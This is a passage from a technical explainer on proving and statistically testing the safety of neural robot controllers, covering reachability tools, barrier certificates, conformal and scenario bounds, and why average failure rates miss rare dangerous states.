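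The computed sets have to contain every state the robot could reach, but they usually contain others too, and this excess can grow at every step. Suppose the corridor robot starts within 10 cm of the centre line, and at each step its policy applies a correction u = −0.5x to the offset x, so that the next offset is x + u. After ten steps, the robot is within 0.1 mm of the centre line. A tool that keeps only an interval for each variable starts with x between −10 and 10 cm and u between −5 and 5 cm, so it puts the next offset between −15 and 15 cm. Because the intervals don't record how u depends on x, this range includes cases where a robot left of the centre line steers further left. After ten steps, the interval extends 5.8 m to each side.

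The shape of the sets causes another error, called the wrapping effect. If the physics rotate a square of states by 45 degrees and the tool encloses the result in an upright square, the new square is 1.41 times as wide. After eight rotations, the true set is back where it began, but the computed set is 16 times as wide as the true one.

Manganaris and colleagues describe how tools moved from boxes to more flexible descriptions. Many now approximate the network's output by a polynomial in the state plus a small error term. In the example, the polynomial −0.5x preserves the link between the state and the network's output, so the tool correctly finds that the next offset is 0.5x. Tools can also split the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each separately, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

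If a computed set touches the unsafe set, the tool has to return "unknown", because the overlap may contain only states the robot can't reach. To show that the policy is unsafe, the tool needs an actual run that enters the unsafe set.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested four tools on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. The following results are typical:

| System | State dimensions | Control steps | Result |
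|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved safety within about 3 seconds |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | Two tools proved it, in 2 and 7 minutes |
| Same robot, trained on sets of states | 4 | 30 | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 50 | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
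| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 500 | One tool proved it, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

The obstacle-avoiding robot is similar to the corridor robot. Its two networks have the same design, with two layers of 64 neurons, but the designers trained one on sets of states instead of single points. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the other, so engineers can make verification much faster by planning for it during training.

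Whether a tool could verify the quadrotor's controller, and how quickly, depended on how it computed sets. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces to prove that the quadrotor reaches its height and stays there. CORA needed about a hundredth of the time. JuliaReach returned "unknown", although simulations had suggested that the controller was correct. It could prove the property only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the original volume.

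The networks in these benchmarks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The 2026 tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although some tools were faster. Problems with few state variables can still be hard. The cart has only four, but its network acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. The docking problem has a simple controller and simple physics. Sasaki and colleagues attribute its difficulty to the safety rule, which ties the spacecraft's speed to its distance from the other spacecraft and is nonlinear in the state variables.

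Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe set to find all the states from which a collision is possible. It treats control as a game between the robot and the worst possible disturbance. The standard method computes the outcome on a grid of states. With 100 points per dimension, a four-dimensional system needs 100 million points and a twelve-dimensional one needs 10²⁴. Researchers have trained networks to approximate the solution in higher dimensions, but the approximation alone doesn't prove that the robot is safe.

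### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A barrier certificate removes the need to compute the sets step by step. It is a function B that gives each state a number and satisfies three inequalities. Let x⁺ be the state that follows x under the policy and a disturbance w.

> B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x in I
>
> B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x in A
>
> B(x⁺) ≤ 0 for every x with B(x) ≤ 0 and every allowed disturbance w in W

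The proof of safety is a short induction. The robot starts in a state where B is at most zero. If B is at most zero at one step, the third inequality makes it at most zero at the next, so it never becomes positive. Since B is positive at every unsafe state, the robot never enters one, however long it runs. Many papers instead require B(x⁺) ≤ B(x) for all states, which is stronger but often more convenient.

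Suppose again that the corridor robot corrects half of its offset x at each step, but that it also receives a push w of up to 10 cm to either side, so its next offset is 0.5x + w. It starts within 10 cm of the centre line, and offsets of 70 cm or more are unsafe. We can use B(x) = |x| − 20, with x in centimetres. B is at most −10 for every start and at least 50 for every unsafe state. If |x| is at most 20, the next offset is at most 10 + 10 = 20 in either direction, so B is still at most 0. All three inequalities hold, so the robot will stay within 20 cm of the centre line forever.

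A Lyapunov function V certifies that the robot approaches a goal. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the robot gets there. Manganaris and colleagues rate certificates as the most scalable of the formal methods they survey, but also the most limited in the properties they can express.

Finding B or V is hard, so researchers often train a second network to serve as the function by penalising violations of the inequalities. A small training loss doesn't prove that the inequalities hold between the training points, so some researchers combine this network with the policy and a model of the physics into a single network, which they give to a network verifier. If the verifier finds a state that violates an inequality, they add the state to the training data, retrain and verify again. Others check the inequalities only on sampled states, which supports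 a statistical claim rather than a proof.

VNN-COMP 2026 included two benchmarks of this kind. One consisted of 12 trained safety certificates to check, for systems with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates valid and finding counterexamples to the other six. The other benchmark concerned a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Two tools solved all 80 problems, but the next best solved only nine.

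With certificates, "every state" means every state in the region where the inequalities must hold, and the guarantee covers unlimited time. A counterexample to an inequality shows that this certificate fails, not that the policy is unsafe. Failing to find any certificate also proves nothing about the policy, because the search may have used the wrong kind of function.

### Limits of the proofs and the replies to them

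A proof about a learned controller applies to a model of the system. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a network has to swing a pendulum into a safe range within half a second and keep it there. Three tools proved that it does so if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that updates its command continuously, and in that model the same network fails. Both results can be correct because they concern different models, but only one of those models can describe a given robot.

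The usual way to handle errors in the model is to treat them as disturbances. If a proof covers every sideways push of up to 10 cm per step, it also covers any error in the modelled physics that moves the robot sideways by no more than that. Engineers can then measure the error on the robot and monitor it during operation. But larger disturbances make the reachable sets larger and the proof harder, and the benchmarks cover little variation. One benchmark, which models a small vehicle, allows an error of only 0.0001 in its acceleration. In an aircraft benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, but the tools used a fixed rule for the choice instead of covering every possible sequence.

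The verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample, although most of these errors came from a single unfinished tool. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run the network. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

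Someone has to write the specification that a proof checks. This is easy for the cruise control benchmark, where the car must keep a distance of 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. Nobody has a comparable formula for "tidy the kitchen". Verification researchers can reply that a safety proof doesn't need one, because it can cover a few rules, such as a speed limit near people, while the robot learns the task through ordinary training.

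Manganaris and colleagues recommend more research on combining rules with rewards. In their example, a rule makes a robot keep returning to its charging station, and a reward encourages it to collect objects in between. Researchers have also tried to derive specifications from demonstrations or written instructions, but mostly in very simple environments.

**Camera input has no tractable formal description.** We can calculate a laser reading, which is a distance, from the robot's position and the walls, but we have no formula for the set of all images that show a corridor with a person in it. The standard image benchmarks therefore allow every pixel to change slightly, which doesn't cover a new poster on the wall or a different time of day. In an indoor robotics benchmark at VNN-COMP, the verifiers must prove that a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. These are realistic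 kinds of movement, but they are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

One way to verify a controller that steers from camera images is to replace the camera with a second network that generates the images. In the aircraft taxiing benchmark, this network generates an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then treat the generator and controller as a single network with four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a real image with an unfamiliar vehicle on the taxiway. Another approach is to model the perception system's errors statistically, but the guarantee then no longer covers every image.

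**Current robot models are far too large for current verification tools.** OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model from 2024, has about seven billion parameters. VGG-16, the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026, is one-fiftieth that size. The quadrotor controller in ARCH-COMP has only about 9,300 parameters, so OpenVLA is roughly 750,000 times as large. The ARCH-COMP comparison is more relevant to safety because, of the two competitions, only ARCH-COMP verifies networks in closed loop. Manganaris and colleagues note that many tools support only shallow or moderately deep networks with simple activations, while the best policies now use transformers and diffusion models. They expect verification to scale to larger models by gradually giving up some of its strong guarantees, for example by proving probabilistic claims over short periods.

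Engineers who want to keep the strong guarantee can verify a smaller component instead of the large model. A control barrier function certifies that a safe action exists in every state in a given region. A filter based on this function can let the large model's action through if it is safe and replace it otherwise. The proof then covers only the filter and the physics, so the large model can be any size. But the filter needs the positions of the robot and the obstacles, and if these come from a camera, the proof again depends on a network that nobody can fully verify.

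## Why a low average failure rate does not protect every state

Because nobody can yet verify the largest robot policies, it's tempting to test them instead and treat the result as a promise about each situation the robot meets. Suppose the corridor robot has completed about 1,530 test runs without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 0.3% at 99% confidence. The argument from there to safety in a particular place goes like this:

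1. The failure rate over environments drawn from D is at most 0.3%.
2. The next environment will be drawn from D.
3. So the next run will fail with probability at most 0.3%.
4. The robot is about to go through door 7, and a low box stands behind it.
5. So this run will fail with probability at most 0.3%.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and it concerns an environment that nobody has looked at yet. Step 4 adds information, and given that information the probability of failure could be anything from 0 to 1, so step 5 doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

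We split each environment into two parts. The first is the starting state x, which is what someone could know before the run, such as the robot's position and the objects on the floor. The second is chance during the run, such as sensor noise. Let r(x) be the probability that a run from x fails. The failure rate F is the average of r(x) over D, so a bound on F limits the average of r but not its largest value.

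### Two policies with the same failure rate

Suppose that each run takes the robot through one of 20 doors. Policy A swerves into the wall when it receives a garbled laser reading, which happens in 0.3% of runs, wherever the robot is. Policy B handles garbled readings but always drives into a low obstacle that stands behind door 7 in 0.3% of runs.

In 1,000 independent test runs, each policy collides three times on average and has a 5% chance of not colliding at all. Both policies have the same probability of producing any given sequence of successes and failures, so no bound based only on these results can distinguish them. More runs would only bring both limits closer to 0.3%.

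If the staff send a second robot through the same door after a crash, it has a 0.3% chance of crashing under policy A but will certainly crash under policy B unless someone has moved the obstacle.

Testers can tell the two policies apart by repeating each failed run ten times in the same environment. Policy B would fail all ten, while policy A would have a 97% chance of completing all ten safely. But testers can only repeat situations that came up in the test. In one test out of twenty, the obstacle never appears, so policy B has no failed run to repeat.

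### What the average does imply

A bound on the average does limit how common dangerous states can be. By Markov's inequality, if F is at most ε, then

> the share of environments with r(x) ≥ t is at most ε / t

These environments alone add at least t times their share to the average, and the average can't exceed ε. For ε = 0.3%, this gives:

| Probability of failure from x | Largest possible share of environments |
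|---|---|
| 1% or more | 30% |
| 10% or more | 3% |
| 50% or more | 0.6% |
| 100% | 0.3% |

Policy B reaches the limit in the last row, so no tighter limit is possible there without further assumptions. The inequality also doesn't identify the dangerous environments.

The same reasoning applies to groups of environments. If a group makes up a share p of D, its failure rate is at most ε/p. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses this step as a baseline that any more sophisticated method should improve on. With ε = 0.3%, the failure rate is at most 3% in a group that makes up a tenth of environments and 30% in one that makes up a hundredth. For groups with a share of 0.3% or less, the bound is at least 100%, so it gives no guarantee. To guarantee a failure rate of 0.3% in every group with a share of at least 1%, the overall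 rate would have to be below 0.003%, and showing that takes about 150,000 runs without a failure.

### The exception for finite systems

A bound on the average failure rate can protect every state when the system has finitely many states, runs from the same state always end the same way, and each state has probability at least p under D. If even one state led to failure, F would be at least p. An upper bound on F that is below p therefore shows, with the same confidence as the bound, that no state leads to failure.

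With 10,000 equally likely states, p is 0.0001. By the zero-failure rule, the tester needs about 46,000 failure-free samples for 99% confidence, whereas testing each state once takes 10,000 runs and gives certainty.

Random sampling takes longer because it repeats states it has already tried. After 46,000 samples, about 100 states on average are still untested. The conclusion still covers them because the sample had a 99% chance of including any particular failing state. As in any such test, the engineers must have fixed the policy before sampling, or it might fail in exactly those 100 states. Visiting every state with 99% probability would take about 138,000 samples. Random sampling without repeats reaches 99% confidence after 9,900 runs, and another 100 runs would cover every remaining state.

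If chance affects the runs, the bound shows only that the failure probability from each state, r(x), is at most ε/p. To keep the probability of failure from each of the 10,000 states to at most 1%, ε must be 0.000001, which takes about 4.6 million failure-free runs.

Every digital simulation has finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. But a state made up of six 32-bit numbers has about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible values, so p is far too small for this argument to be useful.

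### Why continuous states are different

If the starting position can be any real number in a range, each exact position has probability p = 0, and no bound on the average failure rate can be below that. Statisticians have proved that no method of analyzing the data can give a guarantee for each state without further assumptions.

The proofs come from work on conformal prediction, which measures a predictor's errors on held-out data and sets a threshold so that the error on a new case doesn't exceed it with a chosen probability. The held-out and new cases must be exchangeable, which means that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. For the corridor robot, such a predictor could take the starting state and output "safe", "collision" or "either". An output is wrong if it leaves out what then happens. Conformal prediction can guarantee that at most 1% of outputs are wrong on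 average over starting states, but we would like that limit to hold at each starting state.

Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that if a method gives this stronger guarantee for every distribution, its answer must include "collision" at least 99% of the time at almost every start that has probability zero on its own, even if the policy never collides. Such a method would hardly ever declare these starts safe. Vovk adapted the result from Lei and Wasserman (2012), who proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that numerical predictions have the same problem. A predicted range for the robot's smallest clearance, for example, would have to be infinitely wide.

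Vovk's argument runs as follows for the corridor:

1. Suppose that some method does rule out "collision" more than 1% of the time at the starts in some region, after seeing n sample runs.
2. Choose a part of that region so small that n runs would almost certainly miss it. This is possible because no single start has positive probability.
3. Imagine a second world that is identical except that the robot always collides from that small part.
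4. Samples from the two worlds nearly always look the same, so the method still rules out "collision" there more than 1% of the time.
5. In the second world, this answer is always wrong. The method is therefore wrong more than 1% of the time in the small part, which contradicts its guarantee.

If a robot is equally likely to start anywhere in a 20 cm range, it has a one-in-a-million chance of starting in a given strip 0.2 micrometres wide, and 1,000 runs would miss that strip 99.9% of the time. A real robot is unlikely to fail only within so narrow a strip, but ruling this out requires assuming that its behaviour changes smoothly with the state, which the sample does not show. Regions with the same low probability can also be much wider when the state has more dimensions. If six variables are spread evenly over their ranges, a region that covers a tenth of each range has a probability of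 one in a million, and it could easily contain a real hazard.

Formal verification avoids the impossibility result because it starts from a model of the physics that rules out the second world, which sampled outcomes alone can't do.

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, which must hold only for groups above a certain size, but for all of them at once. This is hardly any easier to achieve. They proved that, for continuous data, no method can give substantially narrower predictions than a baseline that multiplies the permitted error by the minimum group size, measured as a fraction of all cases. To guarantee 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases, the baseline needs 99.5% accuracy overall.

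### Conditioning on the sample or on the state

In some papers on conformal prediction, "conditional" guarantees are conditional on the training data, not on individual states. The basic conformal guarantee averages over both the held-out sample and the new case. With 99 held-out cases and a target error of 5%, the actual error rate typically varies by about two percentage points from one held-out sample to another. A guarantee conditional on the training data adds a confidence level to account for this variation, as the bounds from test runs do. Vovk showed that the usual conformal method already provides such a guarantee, with the same margin as Hoeffding's inequality, but the guarantee still averages over new cases.

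*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares three ways to bound the probability that a new run leaves a reachable set estimated from sampled runs: conformal prediction, testing on held-out runs, and the scenario approach, which solves a design problem on sampled constraints.

An average error rate can be close to its target while the rate for one category is much higher, as Vovk's experiment with a spam filter shows. He set a target error of 5%, and over eight repetitions the filter's average error was 5.75%, but it was 3.6% for ordinary email and 9.1% for spam. When he calibrated the two categories separately, the errors were 5.1% and 5.2%.

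### Guarantees for declared groups

Vovk's remedy works because each category has positive probability and therefore appears repeatedly in the data. Robot testers can apply it by listing the groups that matter before they start. If the robot uses all 20 doors equally often, policy B fails in 6% of runs through door 7, which separate results for each door would probably reveal. To show with 99% confidence that all 20 doors have failure rates below 1%, the tester needs about 760 failure-free runs per door, or about 15,000 in total.

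Testing a rare group by random sampling takes many runs. It would take about 150,000 random runs to get 460 with the low obstacle behind door 7. Testers who already suspect that this obstacle causes failures can put it there themselves, as in importance sampling, and policy B would then fail on the first run. But this doesn't help with obstacles that nobody has thought of.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle groups that overlap, such as "door 7", "after dark" and "wet floor". They start from the fact that an error rate is equal to α at almost every x exactly when it is equal to α under every reweighting of the cases. A reweighting makes some cases more common and others rarer. Guaranteeing the error rate under all reweightings is impossible, so they let the user declare a limited family of them. Putting all the weight on one group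 gives a guarantee for that group. With K groups and n held-out cases, their method gives

> α − K / ((n + 1) · P(G)) ≤ error rate in group G ≤ α

The upper limit on a group's error rate holds however rare the group is, and the lower limit shows how overcautious the predictor may be. With 20 groups that each make up 5% of cases, 10,000 held-out cases and α = 5%, the error rate in each group is between 1% and 5%. For a group that makes up 0.3% of cases, there is no useful lower limit, and the predictor might always answer "either". A randomised version of the method has an error rate of exactly α in every group. All these error rates are averages over held-out samples as well as new cases.

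This guarantee applies to the predictor, not the policy, which may be as bad as before. If the robot starts only when the predictor outputs "safe", at most a fraction α of the runs in each group have a collision without a warning.

Reweighting also shows that if no environment becomes more than M times as common as it was under D, the failure rate is at most Mε. With ε = 0.3% and M = 10, the bound is 3%. A guarantee for a single exact state would require M to be infinite.

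Several later methods relax one restriction but keep another:

- *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows groups defined by the outcome as well as the starting conditions. Its error bound grows as the group gets rarer.
- *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) removes the need for a fixed M, but its guarantee is again an average over the new distribution.
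- *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) gives more weight to held-out cases near the current one. It obtains guarantees for individual cases by assuming smoothness and enough data nearby.

*Colorful Pinball* (2025) points out that methods based on nearby cases suffer from the curse of dimensionality. In the example with six variables, a region spanning a tenth of each variable's range would contain an average of 0.001 cases if there were 1,000 held-out cases in total.

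### When someone chooses the state

An adversary who chooses where the robot starts cares about the largest value of r(x), which is 0.3% for policy A and 100% for policy B. Anyone who can experiment with a copy of policy B will find the obstacle after about 333 random attempts on average, and can then cause a crash whenever they like. A caretaker who starts storing a box behind door 7 can cause the same crashes without meaning to.

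Testers can also search for bad states deliberately. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, 2026) compared random starting states with an adversarial search that uses earlier results to pick more informative ones. In simulations of a robot arm, the search estimated the reachable set more accurately with the same number of runs, but accuracy still fell as the number of dimensions grew. They also proved that a bound on the missed probability doesn't limit how far the missed states are from the estimated set, unless one assumes that every neighbourhood of the true set has enough probability. A search that finds no bad states is useful evidence, but like any test on hand-picked cases, it can't show that every state is safe or put a bound on the average failure rate.

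### When the average is the right target

There is a good argument that the average is often what matters. If nobody can tell before a run whether it will be dangerous, the average is the probability of failure given everything anyone knows. It also determines the total harm. Suppose engineers keep the obstacle out of the way in all but 0.1% of policy B's runs, perhaps by asking people to keep the doorway clear. If environments really are random, policy B then causes a third as many collisions as policy A, although it is still certain to crash in its worst state. Someone who compares only worst states would choose policy A and accept more collisions.

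The case for relying on the average is weaker when the same people repeatedly meet the dangerous state, or when someone can recognise it in advance. One example is how self-driving taxis behave around school buses. Waymo reports, from its own analysis, that over more than 270 million miles its taxis were involved in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have been. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes a defect that in certain circumstances caused a taxi to drive on after stopping for a school bus, while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

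The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 23 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). This is roughly one for every two million miles, based on NHTSA's figure of two million miles a week for the whole fleet. Waymo said that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, so a car was also far from certain to fail at any given bus. But illegal passes continued after the company updated its software, and the regulator then opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

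The crash statistics and the reports of bus incidents can both be accurate because they cover different things. A city that wants fewer serious injuries on its roads has good reason to look at the crash rate, but the failure rate at stopped school buses matters more for a child who gets off one every afternoon. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons, when the buses are on the road, rather than to improve its average.

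## Safety certificates checked on sampled states

A barrier certificate covers dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, because its inequalities must hold at every relevant state. Proving that they do is often too hard for a large network or a system with many state variables, so many researchers train a network to serve as the certificate and test its inequalities on a sample of states. Testing each state takes only one evaluation of the policy and one simulated step. If the corridor robot's certificate passes at 10,000 random states, then by the zero-failure rule we can be 99% confident that its inequalities fail at no more than 0.046% of states. But a barrier certificate proves safety by induction, which requires the inequalities to hold at every relevant state.

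In *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates*, Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2022) trained a barrier function that takes laser readings as its input instead of the robot's position. The robot therefore needs no map and can cope if someone moves an obstacle. They proved that their controller avoids collisions and reaches its goal if the learned functions are valid, and in tests it stayed safe in environments it had not seen in training. But they learned the functions from samples and claimed only that these are valid with high probability. They also had to assume that no obstacle has spikes thinner than the gap between neighbouring laser beams.

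### The scenario bound

Suppose engineers look for a certificate with d adjustable numbers, and each of N sampled states adds one constraint to an optimisation problem. The scenario approach bounds the probability ε that a new state violates the solution. If the problem is convex, which means that any average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, the limit at confidence 1 − δ is the solution of

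> Σ from i = 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ

This is the exact binomial limit for a test with d − 1 failures, so each adjustable number after the first loosens the limit as much as one failure would in a test of a finished policy.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives a short argument for a bound on the average probability of a violation. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d of the constraints determine the solution, and removing any other constraint leaves it unchanged. If a new state is added to the N sampled states and the problem is solved again, the solution changes only if the new state's constraint is one of those that determine it. Otherwise, the original solution already satisfies the new constraint. All N + 1 states are equally likely to be the new one, so the average probability of a violation is at most d/(N + 1).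 With ten variables and 999 sampled states, this bound is 1%. The bound that holds with 99% confidence is about 1.9%.

A few awkward states can make the best certificate far too cautious, so engineers may discard k of them. The average limit then rises to (k + d)/(N + 1), because the new state could also have been one of the discarded ones. In the high-confidence version, the sum runs to k + d − 1 and is multiplied by C(k + d − 1, k), which accounts for choosing the discarded states after seeing them.

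Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and d would be in the thousands or millions. Engineers therefore usually train the network by any method they like, freeze it, and use new samples to adjust only one number, such as a safety margin.

### The split-conformal threshold

Split conformal prediction also adjusts one number. Each of N held-out states gets a score, such as the amount by which it violates the barrier inequality. The threshold q is the score in position

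> ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest

where α is the target error rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 999 states and α = 1%, q is the 990th lowest score, or the tenth highest. A new state's score is above q with probability at most 1% on average over samples. For the particular sample that the engineers drew, they can say with 99% confidence only that the probability is below about 1.9%. To bring that limit down to 1%, they would have to use the third-highest score instead.

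Choosing q is a scenario problem with d = 1, since q is the smallest number that is at least as large as all but k of the scores. The extra factor is then 1, and the scenario formula gives exactly the conformal limit. The two methods therefore produce the same set whenever they discard the same number of samples. Calafiore credits O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos with establishing this link and extends it to more general design problems with discarded samples.

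Dietrich and colleagues derived a combination of sample size and error rate for which the sets are identical. The resulting equations were numerically unstable, so their experiments compared the methods at two sample sizes instead. They first fitted an ellipse to the reachable states of a Duffing oscillator, a simple system that can behave chaotically. Both methods then shrank the ellipse, with a target of 5% and a confidence parameter of δ = 10⁻⁹:

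| Samples | Scenario method discards | Conformal method discards | Resulting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72,347 | 3,231 | 3,616 | Nearly identical |
| 1,047 | 6 | 51 | Area smaller by 0.2 (scenario) and 3.2 (conformal) |

The conformal counts follow from the formula for q. With 1,047 samples, the sets differ because the scenario method guarantees a 5% error rate with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, while the conformal method achieves 5% on average and could guarantee only about 10% at that confidence. With 72,347 samples, the conformal error rate varies so little from one set of samples to another that this difference hardly matters.

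A certificate usually has several inequalities, and a prediction of the robot's path has an error at every step. Calafiore's rule is to bound each part separately, then add up the allowed risks (ε) and the chances that the bounds are wrong (δ). Engineers can then allow more risk where a tight limit would be hard to achieve. But splitting a 1% risk equally over seventy steps would require about 62,000 runs without a violation for 99% confidence. If engineers fix the relative widths of the error bounds for all steps beforehand and score each run by its worst step, 460 runs are enough.

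### From sampled states to failures per run

A small ε over sampled states doesn't imply a small failure rate over runs. We can derive the connection in four steps:

1. Let G be the set of states where the barrier inequality fails. A sampled state lies in G with probability at most ε.
2. Suppose that, at every step, the robot is at most K times as likely to be in any given region as a sampled state is. The robot is then in G at that step with probability at most Kε.
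3. By the union bound, the robot enters G at some point in T steps with probability at most KTε.
4. If the robot never enters G, the inequality holds at every step of the run, so the run is safe.

> F(π) ≤ K · T · ε

K is at least 1 because the robot is always in some state. With K = 1, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1 and therefore vacuous.

The true failure rate can be that high. For example, a guard robot might patrol a loop of 1,000 cells around a building. It starts in a random cell and moves forward one cell per step, so at every step it is equally likely to be in any cell, and K is 1. If the inequality fails in one cell, ε is 0.001. But every run of 1,000 steps passes through that cell, so if the robot crashes there, every run fails.

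K can also be much larger than 1, especially for a good controller. The corridor robot halves its offset at each step and starts anywhere within 10 cm of the centre line. After ten steps without pushes, it is always within 0.1 mm of the line, but only about 1 in 1,000 states sampled evenly from the starting range are that close. K is therefore about 1,000, and it doubles with each further step. Random pushes lower K because they spread out the robot's positions. If each push is equally likely to be anything up to 10 cm to either side, and the test states are sampled evenly from the 20 cm on each side that the certificate covers, K is 2. With ε = 0.1% and seventy steps, the bound on the failure rate is then 14%.

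One could lower K by sampling one random step from each of the policy's own runs as a test state. The bound is then Tε, which still includes the factor T.

### Sampling whole runs

Treating a whole run as one data point, as the earlier bounds on failure rates do, fixes this problem. If 460 random runs are all safe, the failure rate is below 1% at 99% confidence, whatever K and T are. For the corridor robot with random pushes, those runs take about 32,000 simulated steps, while getting the same bound from single states would take about 64,000. In general, sampling states takes K times as many simulated steps as sampling runs.

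A bound obtained by sampling whole runs applies only to runs of one length, with starting states and disturbances each drawn from one distribution, whereas a valid barrier certificate covers unlimited time and every allowed disturbance. The bound also does not require a certificate, because the tester can count collisions instead. The certificate may still be useful during operation, for example to decide when a backup controller should take over.

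*Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi et al., 2020) is an early example of the approach. It uses recorded runs, without a model of the physics, to learn functions that certify stability, and it bounds the probability that a learned function fails to certify a new run.

In 2023 and 2024, Albert Lin and Somil Bansal developed checks for neural reachable tubes. A network approximates the solution of a Hamilton–Jacobi problem to estimate how far the robot can stay from failure from each starting state. The states with a positive estimate form the claimed safe set. The tester samples starting states from this set, runs the network's policy from each one, and raises the cutoff above zero until few or no failures remain. The scenario bound then limits the share of the remaining set from which the policy fails. Lin and Bansal applied their methods to multi-vehicle collision avoidance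 and rocket landing, which have too many state variables to solve on the usual grid.

Dietrich and colleagues found an error in the conformal version from 2024. Lin and Bansal used the number of failures in the sample to set α, but the conformal guarantee requires α to be fixed in advance. A union bound over all possible numbers of failures corrects this but loosens the result. In the oscillator experiments with 1,500 test samples, the corrected conformal limit averaged 2.80%, compared with 2.26% from the exact binomial bound. With 15,000 samples, the limits were 0.84% and 0.73%. Dietrich and colleagues generally recommend the binomial bound for checking a finished set and scenario optimisation for designing one.

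Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, used both kinds of sample. Their filter lets an ordinary controller act as long as a learned Hamilton–Jacobi function predicts safety above a threshold at the next state, and otherwise switches to a backup policy. To set the threshold, they took one random state from each of many runs, simulated the backup policy from there, and measured how much the function had overestimated safety. However, a new threshold changes when the backup takes over, and therefore which states the robot visits. They acknowledge that this may violate the exchangeability assumption, so they froze the complete filter, ran it from newly drawn starting states, and applied conformal prediction to the smallest safety margin in each run. With 999 runs, if the tenth-lowest margin is positive, a new run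 fails with probability at most 1% on average.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, also label whole runs as safe or unsafe, whereas earlier work on PAC barrier certificates labelled individual states. They fit two simple barrier functions to a compressed version of the camera images. One defines a cautious safe region and the other a more generous one. They then give the policy extra training in the states between the two regions. For a simulated four-legged robot, this lowered the permitted violation rate from 11% to 9% for the cautious region and from 41% to 18% for the generous one. For a cart balancing a pole, the rates fell from 21% to 10% and from 48% to 15%, respectively.

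Even the best of these limits allows about one unsafe run in eleven. The limits may also be somewhat too low. For a function with one adjustable number and no violations, the formula gives a limit of zero at any sample size, whereas the zero-failure rule gives 4.6/N at 99% confidence.

### Regions 6 and 224 times as large

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use sampled runs to extend the region in which a policy may operate. They start with an ellipsoid of states in which a linear controller provably keeps a linear model of the robot stable. Then they train a neural policy on this region and test it on random runs. If the policy fails a run, they add that run to the training set and train the policy further. Once it passes, they enlarge the ellipsoid along one axis and repeat until no axis can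 grow further.

The final region was 6.14 times as large as the certified one for a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor, which has twelve. Most of the difference between these factors comes from the number of dimensions. If the factors refer to volume, which the method tries to maximise, the axes grew by an average of about 57% in both cases, since 1.57⁴ is about 6 and 1.57¹² is about 224.

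With ε = δ = 1%, the check shows with 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs violate a safety limit or fall below a stated level of performance. Each run starts at a random point in the ellipsoid, has random disturbances and lasts for a fixed time. The check doesn't show that any particular starting state is safe, or that the robot will stay safe after that time. The proof for the smaller region covers every state in it for unlimited time, but it applies to the linear controller and doesn't account for anything the linear model leaves out. The factors of 6 and 224 therefore come from comparing a weaker claim about one controller with a stronger claim about another.

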